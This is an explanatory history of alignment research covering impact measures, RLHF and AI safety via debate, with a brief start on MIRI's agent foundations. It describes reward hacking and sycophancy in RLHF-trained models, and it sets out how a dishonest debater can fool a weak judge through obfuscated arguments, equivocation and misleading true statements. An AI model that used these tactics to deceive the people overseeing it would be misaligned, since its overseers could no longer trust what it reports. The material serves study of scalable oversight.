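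The most basic disagreement was over which disaster to prepare for. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expected AI to make the world change faster and faster until people gradually lost control of it. An AI system that helped people through such a period would have to do a great deal, and he did not see how the terrible outcomes involved more impact than the good ones. He thought low impact would mainly be useful in a world that could already build transformative AI and had agreed not to use it. Gridworld experiments could not settle this disagreement because it depended on a judgement about how history will go.

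Other objections concerned physics. Daniel Filan pointed out that any computer doing important work changes the movement of air, then the weather, then who meets whom and which children are born. If a measure counts all these effects, every act has enormous impact. If it counts only what people care about, someone has to teach the agent what that is, and might as well teach it human values directly. Filan called this more an impression than a belief. Krakovna, whose method was under discussion, shared the worry, fearing that random auxiliary goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules, and that an agent not penalized for unpredictable effects might learn to cause harm through them.

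Turner replied that AUP measures change in what the agent can do, and that his critics kept treating it as a measure of change in the world. He gave the example of an agent that can either rotate a distant shell of the universe it can never visit or ruin the Earth while sparing what it needs itself. Relative reachability treats the rotation as the largest possible impact, since none of the old states can come back. AUP barely penalizes the rotation but does penalize ruining the Earth. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show that randomly chosen goals would pick out the abilities people care about, which Krakovna had questioned with her point about air molecules.

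Rohin Shah doubted that a measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the agent useful. He expected that relaxing AUP enough to permit interesting plans would also permit catastrophic ones. Abram Demski disliked giving developers a setting that trades off safety against capability. He also warned that an agent could optimise hard to exploit the flaws in a slightly wrong measure, and he preferred methods that make the agent optimise less. Wei Dai thought AUP aimed only to avoid catastrophes, so an agent that relied on it alone for safety could still do too much ordinary damage to be suitable for everyday work.

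In both the gridworlds and SafeLife, a heavy enough penalty stopped the agent from doing its job. Yet some SafeLife settings reduced side effects while keeping nearly full reward, so the trade-off was milder there than Shah's argument suggests. Krakovna had proposed moving beyond gridworlds, for instance to Atari games, to find out whether the problems she worried about were fatal. SafeLife partly did this, and a later reply in the discussion cited it while admitting that it was very different from the real world. SafeLife hardly tested her worry about air molecules, because nearly everything on its board is a cell that the agent can see. The game also had no counterpart to Shah's catastrophic plans.

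Evan Hubinger reached a similar verdict by a different argument in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*. He did not find impact measures promising for specifying the right objective or for getting a trained model to adopt it. He thought a better understanding of impact could instead help to check that one part of a model, its optimisation procedure, favours no particular values. His argument was again about usefulness and did not rely on a failed experiment.

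### The proponents' later view

By 2022 Turner had come to agree with the pessimists. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* he called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), though he was still pleased that one random goal had produced cautious behaviour in a complicated world. He wished he had stopped working much sooner on impact measures and the theorems about power-seeking that grew out of them. Those theorems became part of his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He wrote that he had preferred familiar problems with clear boundaries because proving new theorems felt good.

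He acknowledged that he had little evidence for the change. He had become hopeful about a different approach to alignment, and older ones, including AUP, then looked worse to him, although his new understanding gave him no specific objection to them. He suspected that he had clung to the older ideas to avoid admitting how confused he was.

Krakovna agreed, replying that impact measures were "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)" and that she had moved on as well. Both formulas' first authors had now given up on the agenda within about four years of proposing them. Their judgment carries some weight, since they knew the methods better than anyone and had reason to defend them. But neither cited a new experiment, and the largest published test, SafeLife, had gone fairly well.

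Turner gave a more concrete reason in October 2024. He had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and from agents trained in simulated games, but it came from language models instead. He predicted that a robot built on such a model might break a vase through clumsiness, but was unlikely to understand that its owner wanted a clean room and still smash the vase to finish sooner. He added that AUP might one day suit agents built on language models, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has since adapted AUP's penalty for overseeing AI systems.

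## Learning from human feedback, 2017 to 2023

Researchers working on impact measures assumed that designers would get the reward wrong, and tried to limit the damage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is meant to improve the reward itself by learning it from people's judgements. Researchers worried about AI risk did much of the early work on RLHF, and every large AI developer later adopted it. Some of their colleagues now criticise them for this, because they think RLHF mainly improved AI products and sped up the race to build more powerful ones.

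### How the method works

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented a way to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good performance but can't easily demonstrate it or define it with a formula. The agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to watch and score. So people judged a small sample, and a second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their judgements.

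Training has three parts, which ran at the same time in 2017. In the first, the agent acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person can pick the better clip, call them equal or decline to compare them. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

In the second part, the reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip and adds these up to a total, R. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from pairwise contests, turns two totals into the probability that the person prefers clip 1:

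P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) )

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

loss = − Σ [ μ₁ ln P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 ≻ 1) ]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0; if they chose clip 2, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1; for a tie, both are one half. If the reward model gives clip 1 a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers clip 1. If the person does choose clip 1, that comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If they choose clip 2, it adds 1.31, and training raises clip 2's total relative to clip 1's.

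In the third part, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to earn as much predicted reward as it can.

For a language model, the two clips become two answers to the same request. Developers also add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which the 2017 algorithm did not have. The model then earns, for answer y to request x,

r(x, y) − β ln [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives this answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the original gives it. β sets how heavily the model is penalized for drifting from the original. If training has made an answer eight times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.21. The reward model is unreliable on answers unlike any that people have compared, and the penalty discourages the model from moving towards them. The formula looks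 much like an impact measure, with a reward, a weight and a deviation from a comparison point. But the deviation is in the model's answers, so nobody has to list the states of the world.

### Robots, games and InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues first tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks, hiding each task's reward formula from the agent. With 700 comparisons, their agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Comparisons from people were usually only slightly less useful than those computed from the formula, though on some tasks they were half as efficient. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, and on two tasks one of the researchers gave the feedback.

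Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, agents learned a good deal in most of the seven games and matched ordinary reinforcement learning in some. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game confuse people.

In the more important test, on a task with no formula, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. The method was also cheap. An Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. Many researchers had thought that training on human judgements would cost too much to be practical, and these results were good evidence against that view.

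OpenAI then applied RLHF to language models, and in 2022 published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In its best-known result, raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Feedback had made up for a more than hundredfold difference in the number of parameters, which are a model's adjustable weights. The raters' preference may exaggerate the gain. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had trained the model to please its labellers, and so had probably fitted it too closely to their tastes. Ngo (2026) had relied on the hundredfold figure in *What just happened?*, and conceded that correcting for this could bring it "a long way down".

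### What its developers hoped it would lead to

Few of the people behind RLHF thought it would be enough. Christiano, its best-known advocate, wrote in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that he had expected simple versions to run into trouble and perhaps fail completely, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an action and because a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He worked on RLHF so that he and others could start fixing these problems.

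His own preferred fix was iterated amplification, in which people answer a hard question by having AI assistants work on its parts. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, wanted to move on to debate. Jan Leike proposed recursive reward modelling, in which systems trained by RLHF help people judge the next system. All three need a way to train a model on a limited supply of expensive judgements, and RLHF provides one.

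Christiano had planned to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Both plans were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. He was further off about scale, having expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. That estimate was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Since the next steps had to wait for bigger models, he could have left RLHF to others and spent the time on something that worked at small scale. He considers this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. Ngo says that, to a first approximation, the next step never came, though whether that is right depends on how one judges later work on debate.

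### What it left unsolved

People can reward only what they can see. The standard robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty in their 2017 experiments because a person watching a video cannot see torque. This was sensible in an experiment, but an agent trained only on people's judgements of videos is not penalised for straining its joints. Similarly, a person rating a language model's answer may be unable to tell whether a confident statement is true. Christiano accepts that RLHF can remove behaviour that looks bad while leaving bad behaviour that looks fine.

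An agent can also exploit the reward model's mistakes. In one test, Christiano and colleagues used comparisons computed from the true reward and collected them all at the start of training. The reward model then learned only part of what mattered. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally over and over. Continuing to collect comparisons during training helped. In later work on summarising text, OpenAI's researchers measured how hard they could optimise against a reward model before the results got worse. This showed developers roughly when to stop optimising but did not correct the reward model's mistakes.

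Sycophancy and reward hacking were still problems in 2026. Both were among the ten failures that Anthropic's automated researchers worked on that August. Sycophancy is what one would expect from rewarding answers that people like. Holding the model close to a frozen copy of itself helped reduce it, so the idea behind the drift penalty is still useful.

Developers have handed much of the judging to AI. An early example was Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which replaced human feedback with feedback from a model. This makes feedback cheaper, but someone still has to check the model's judgments. Ngo suspects that Anthropic now relies on AI help too much to know whether its models are deceiving it. Sam Marks, who leads the company's scalable oversight team, replied to Ngo's post at length but did not address this suspicion. He did list making training environments harder to hack among the practical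 jobs that safety researchers should help with.

### Whether RLHF made ChatGPT succeed

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat assistant trained with RLHF, in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Christiano published his defence of RLHF that month, and the argument over it has continued since.

Paul Christiano thought RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success. He believed ChatGPT did well because anyone could talk to it in a free, simple interface, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. OpenAI, he thought, could have got a very similar effect from supervised learning, which trains a model to imitate examples of good dialogue. Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and thought supervised training would have made it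 much harder to stop the model from saying controversial things.

Settling this requires comparing RLHF with the next best method, which the most quoted evidence often doesn't do. The InstructGPT sentence that Ngo uses against Christiano refers to the larger model only as "GPT-3". Ngo adds that OpenAI had already given that model supervised fine-tuning. If so, the result is strong evidence against Christiano, but if the larger model was plain GPT-3, the result shows only that RLHF beats no fine-tuning. Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot", but Hassabis was also comparing RLHF with raw networks.

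Two of OpenAI's models make a better comparison. The company trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning on the model outputs that people had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. In side-by-side tests Christiano had seen, text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. One commenter, though, had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better from the first day. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models, which would confound the comparison. And because text-davinci-002 had learned from human ratings too, the comparison is little guide to how a chatbot would perform if it learned only from written examples.

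Habryka's best evidence was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft put into its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. He called it economically unviable and took it to show what a company gets without RLHF, but he relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, neither trained with RLHF, did not. Users were also planting web pages for Sydney to find, which complicates any comparison with a chatbot that could not search the web. Three years later, Ngo cites Sydney as a model trained without RLHF and does not mention that this is uncertain.

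The two comparisons may conflict less than they seem to. A commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only slightly and does more to prevent terrible ones. Side-by-side tests on ordinary requests would mostly not show the reduction in terrible answers, but it would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. If the guess is right, Christiano was too quick to infer a small commercial effect from a small difference in quality.

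### Whether someone else would have done it

Christiano's second defence was that other people would have developed RLHF anyway, once it was worth money. There is some support for this in the 2017 paper, where Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was to make it work with large neural networks and harder tasks.

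Habryka asked for an example of an RLHF team that did not owe its existence to Christiano's circle. The early record has no clear example. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Irving had left OpenAI before he led DeepMind's work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Christiano suggested John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT. He thought Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. The lack of an independent team before 2022 is weaker evidence than it seems, because few companies had a language model good enough to sell.

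One critic argued that if others would have built RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. That is a fair answer, but timing matters for the harms too. If RLHF brought alignment research forward by a year, it may also have brought commercial chatbots forward.

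Habryka's and Christiano's estimates of ChatGPT's effect were closer than their argument suggested. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT added about $10 billion to investment in AI, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano first called the figure unreasonable, but accepted it as plausible once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting. Christiano guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka said 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would fund more dangerous research than most AI spending does. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which makes its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano estimated that all his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by perhaps a few days.

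These are guesses that neither man could test. Measuring the effect as a few weeks' delay also leaves out what worried Habryka most after the speed-up itself, which was that Google and Microsoft had begun to race.

### Ngo's history of alignment staff

In August 2026 Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, made the broader accusation that alignment researchers had done much of the work that turned language models into products at the three leading companies. He argued that the term "alignment research" had lost most of its meaning as a result.

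According to Ngo, Dario Amodei pushed to scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI partly on the grounds that alignment research needed stronger models. Schulman's team there built WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, and several researchers joined because they cared about alignment. Ngo remembers the argument that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Someone who was on the team at the time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, Irving helped persuade the company to take large language models seriously, and in 2020 he started work on Gopher, its first. Sparrow followed, and Ngo considers it important to the development of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant as a way of tackling alignment directly, and Ngo treats that assistant as the forerunner of Claude.

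Ngo uses this history to argue against the claim that someone else would have done the work anyway. The people most likely to have done it were also alignment researchers, and they were telling themselves the same thing. Suppose three groups would each have built a chatbot if the other two had not. Each can truthfully say that its own work changed little, but if all three had stopped, the chatbot would have come later. This is a good objection to judging each researcher's choice separately. It does not show how much later the chatbot would have come, since companies with no interest in alignment were also working on AI.

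Ngo thinks nobody can reliably work out whether the acceleration was bad for the world. He claims more firmly that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend should not have great power. Much of his case therefore rests on their motives, which are harder to document than who built what.

### Replies to Ngo

Marks agreed that many of Ngo's examples had made AI more commercially valuable, but defended the decision to start with RLHF as a baseline. Without it, he argued, researchers who later tested debate could not tell whether any gains came from the debating or from the human ratings that debate also uses. This argument justifies building RLHF as an experiment, but does less to justify putting it into a product.

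Marks also wanted the benefits counted. He wrote that present systems could cause far more havoc than they do but mostly refrain, that they write out something close to their reasoning in words people can read, and that they help with work that has no automatic test of success. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but put most of this down to luck. Neither offered a way to separate luck from good work. Marks has an interest in the answer, since he does this kind of research at one of the companies Ngo criticises.

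Another commenter argued that Ngo could not avoid estimating the harm. The people he criticises knew that speeding up AI was a downside and believed that other effects outweighed it, so to show that they were wrong by their own standards, he would have to compare the two. Ngo admitted that he could not, because the relevant counterfactuals were too hard to evaluate. He said this was also why people could so easily use them to excuse what they already wanted to do.

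They also disagreed about whether starting early makes the later stages safer. Christiano had argued in 2023 that holding back RLHF would let untapped ability build up in AI systems and make progress more abrupt when someone released it. Ngo answered that, on the simplest view of progress, starting earlier just lets people get further. A defender of Christiano's position replied that the argument was about the pace of change once systems become dangerous. If systems reach that stage early, less computing power is available and each further advance takes longer, so people have more time to respond. Another reply was that the timing may have worked out badly, with AI starting to improve itself just as spending on chips rises fastest.

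Ngo withdrew his claim that Amodei was unwilling to delay even a paper on how language models improve with scale, after readers showed him evidence that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months. He also learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic thinkers, had praised OpenAI's work on summarising text when it came out, because the researchers had foreseen that optimising too hard against a reward model would fail and had measured the point at which it did. Ngo said this moved him a little towards seeing RLHF as "a reasonable bet at the time" that looks bad only in hindsight.

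## Debate before capable language models, 2018 to 2022

In RLHF, people can reward only what they can judge. Debate is meant to overcome this limit by rewarding a second AI system for pointing out flaws in an answer that a person would miss. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their central claim was that in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Most of the work up to 2022 tested whether this is true when the judge is a person.

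### The game

Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most useful, true information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent gains exactly what the other loses, so neither has a reason to help the other deceive the judge.

Both agents can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as Go programs had recently done. As in RLHF, a second model can learn to predict the judges' verdicts. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer.

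Irving and colleagues gave the example of two agents debating where a judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent sees no statement that would change the judge's mind. An agent that changes its answer halfway, say to Hawaii, has admitted defeat. Instead of listing the merits of each place, the agents follow a single line through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both choose their strongest reply each time, that line is evidence about the whole tree.

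Neither agent in a debate has to lie. Both may give the same answer, and proponents hope that training pushes both towards the truth, because a false statement gives the opponent something to attack.

### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Working alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class P. If one agent can give it a solution to check, it can settle those in NP, which includes many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If two opposed agents debate in front of it, it can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

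Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can decide hard questions. There are 6 primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims 7. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and says there are 4 up to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice now claims 1 prime from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the 2. She says one of them is 13 or 14 and the other is 15 or 16. Bob challenges the last pair, and Alice has to name a number, say 15. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and see that 15 is 3 × 5, so it isn't prime. Each challenge halves the range, so exposing a lie about the first billion numbers would take about 30 challenges.

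The general proof is short because it uses the known theorem that any problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a question of the form "is there a first move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, after which the judge says yes?" This is the same as asking whether Alice can win however Bob plays, so with optimal play she wins exactly when the answer is yes.

The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and follows an algorithm suited to the problem, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob always knew how many primes each half contained. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They also listed ten reasons to worry. Two were that people may hold on to a false belief whatever anyone argues, and that agents that play well but not perfectly may still mislead.

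### The pixel experiment

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images instead of text, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them.

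| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar free to change digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Accuracy rose even though half of the pixels in each debate came from an opponent trying to fool the judge. Much of the gain depended on making the dishonest debater commit to one digit before the debate began. In the stricter test, an image counted as a success only if the honest debater beat all nine possible lies about it. In most of the lies that worked, the dishonest debater claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that the honest debater could reveal only nonzero pixels, and so could not show the judge a blank space where an 8 would have a line.

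Both debaters were untrained search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge throughout. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the honest debater wins when play is close to optimal and the judge is a fixed program. It did not test whether training would produce such play or whether a person could judge it.

OpenAI also built a website where people could play a similar game. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and talked to a judge who could not see it, and each could reveal one pixel. In informal play, the honest side usually won. If Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, Bob may answer that it is a blade of grass, but then he has to explain why the area above and below isn't green. The two eventually disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals, but few real questions can be settled by one indisputable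 fact.

### People in place of machines

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates with people as both debaters and judges. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how two debaters who understood a physics problem argued for different answers, one of them honestly, before a judge who did not understand it. The difference in knowledge stood in for the difference between a person and a much more capable AI system. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One problem is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts.

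The first debates, in free text, went badly. Workers hired online hurried through the transcripts, but debates also failed with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team then gave up measuring small improvements and set a target for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes. They reasoned that if honesty had the systematic advantage in practice that it has in theory, the advantage should be obvious.

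From then on, the researchers worked mostly by playing the debate game among themselves. When they found a trick that let the dishonest side win, they changed the rules to stop it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) listed the main tricks and remedies.

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule meant to stop it |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Each new round deals with a single disputed claim from the last one |
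| Made true statements that were misleading together | Debaters may argue about which answer the round's statements favour |
| Used an expression in two senses | Cross-examination |
| Kept returning to the same question to force a draw | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next point |

The payment rule uses the debaters' knowledge of who is lying. A judge who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake doesn't know which accusation to look into. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times to reach it, because winning makes up for the loss, while a dishonest debater who gives up points to pursue a mistake that doesn't exist never gets them back.

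Cross-examination addresses ambiguity in debaters' arguments. In a debate about an iceberg containing trapped air, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, a larger displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning supported the half of the argument under attack, and the honest debater had 250 characters to explain the switch.

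Under the new rule, called cross-examination, the opponent can question a copy of the debater as it was when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which half the opponent has since attacked, so it can't tailor its answer. If copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Developers can save copies of an AI system, but the human players had to imitate this, for instance by replaying an earlier round. As in the pixel game, the liar does worse when committed to one story. Cross-examination also extended the theory from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

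Barnes told AXRP in 2021 that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. It was good for finding loopholes, but it could not show how often debate would succeed once the known loopholes were closed.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters could still exploit one loophole by making a wrong argument whose mistake their opponent could not find. Barnes came across an early case while playing both sides of a debate about whether one of two pipes would squirt water further. She was sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one pipe would squirt further. She knew this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

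Barnes and Christiano concluded that a dishonest debater could often do this deliberately. They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them is extremely hard. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that it has none. He divides the candidates for the smaller factor into two ranges, each equally likely to contain it, and says that neither does. One of these statements is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. So she guesses, and he divides the range she challenges in the same way. After ten rounds, the chance that she is still challenging a false statement is 1 in 1,024, and it takes roughly a thousand rounds to narrow the range to a single number. The judge then checks that number, finds that it isn't a factor, and rules for the dishonest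 debater.

Bob won the argument about primes up to 16 by the same repeated halving, but he knew at every step which half was wrong.

The honest debater has a proof that the quick primality test works, but the dishonest debater can make the same complaint about it, that it contains a mistake he can't locate. Every step the judge checks in the honest proof is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest argument. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, since a judge could probably learn that factoring is much harder than checking a primality test. They were more worried about physics, where they said they could build such arguments for every question they had studied and saw nothing that marked them as dishonest.

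The dishonest debater starts from a false answer and picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer. Because the answer is false, one of these two steps must be wrong, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater then argues for each step in the same way. After ten layers, the argument has about a thousand steps, of which perhaps only one is wrong.

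A judge can't distrust arguments just for being long, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of some honest arguments, and one had about 30 steps when it was less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of the final steps to side with the honest debater on them. An expert may know the right answer from experience, through concepts the judge lacks, and be unable to turn that knowledge into steps a layperson can check.

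This undermined the most important implication of the 2018 theorem. Debate relies on factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard questions break down into pieces a person can handle, and the theorem had suggested that the number of pieces hardly mattered. Barnes and Christiano put the limit of what debaters with limited computing power could prove at a class called MA, roughly the problems for which one side can write out a complete proof and the judge can check it with the help of random numbers. In that case, the debaters might as well write out their whole proofs and let a model trained to imitate a human checker read them. Barnes and Christiano thought iterated amplification probably had the same problem.

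The evidence for the problem was informal. Irving and others had raised the theoretical difficulty years before, and the new observation was that people could exploit it in ordinary language. But the team had not systematically asked other physicists to look for the flaws, and Barnes told AXRP that they had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. She was still pessimistic, and said the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping".

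### Two tests with readers

The first sizeable controlled studies came from a group centred on New York University. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters, each supporting one answer with one to three short quotations. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had argued for, and a larger bonus if that answer was wrong.

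The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds for each question, not enough time to read the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well. Three workers judged each question in each condition.

One weakness of this design was that neither argument was written in response to the other, whereas debaters attack each other's case. The group therefore ran a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), in which professional writers added a reply to each argument. This time the group chose the best 16 of 32 judges, gave them up to five minutes per judgment and let them abstain.

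| Share of correct answers | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn: wrong answer tempts both hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| One turn: wrong answer tempts hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| One turn: wrong answer tempts careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Two turns: first judgment | – | 74.8% | 72.8% |
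| Two turns: second judgment, after the replies | – | 74.8% | 72.2% |

Quotations helped judges, but adding arguments brought no further improvement. The small drop in the second study was not statistically significant. When the group changed the payments so that a question was worth answering only if the judge was at least 75% sure, judges who saw the arguments and replies gave 4.9 correct answers for every wrong one, the same as judges who saw only quotations.

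Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, since raters gave the arguments in the second study an average of more than 7 out of 10. Time pressure also looks unlikely, since raising the limit from 60 to 120 seconds in pilot tests for the first study made almost no difference. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them. But those who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who did not.

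Quotations, the helpful part of these debates, resemble the pixels in the pixel game because an interested party selects which hidden evidence to reveal but cannot falsify it. Both studies found no further benefit from the debaters' prose, which people have to rely on when a question has no text or image behind it.

Still, these were weak tests of the 2018 proposal. The writers never argued live, could not press an opponent on one disputed point, and were not trained over many games. Parrish and colleagues said debate could help with other tasks, such as highly technical ones. Barnes had also pointed out that a single transcript need not convince anyone, because it is good evidence only if the losing side argued as well as it could. This explains an unpersuasive transcript better than it explains the accuracy figures. Training rewards whichever side the judge picks, so it depends on the judge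 being reliable, and on this task the arguments made judges no more reliable than quotations alone did.

### The end of 2022

None of these studies had trained AI systems to argue in prose and then checked whether they became more honest, but language models were getting good enough to try. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), Irving discussed three projects meant to help make AI debate possible: using language models to find flaws in language models, getting them to support their claims with citations, and working out how uncertain they should be about the quality of an answer.

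By then the original group had dispersed. Irving had moved to DeepMind and Amodei to Anthropic. Christiano had left OpenAI by April 2021 and was starting his own research organisation. Barnes was still at OpenAI that month but no longer worked on debate. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* started from the 2018 proposal and a newer agenda by researchers at New York University and Anthropic.

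## Programmes whose own authors reported failure, 2018 to 2025

Turner and Barnes each lost confidence in a method they had helped develop, and said so as individuals. Four organisations also dropped or changed a main line of alignment research in these years: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Ought, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC). MIRI and Redwood wrote plainly that they had missed their aims. Ought described its changes of direction as progress, and a researcher who had left ARC gave the frankest account of its difficulties.

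### MIRI's theory of agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, he came to believe this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. Its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) starts from the argument that more resources help with nearly any goal, so a superintelligent agent would have a reason to take resources that people are using.

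From 2013 MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, a mathematical theory of what an agent is and how it should reason. In most reinforcement learning experiments, the agent is separate from its environment, but a real AI system is part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world. It may have to reason about itself, and its own parts may have conflicting goals. MIRI called this the problem of embedded agency.

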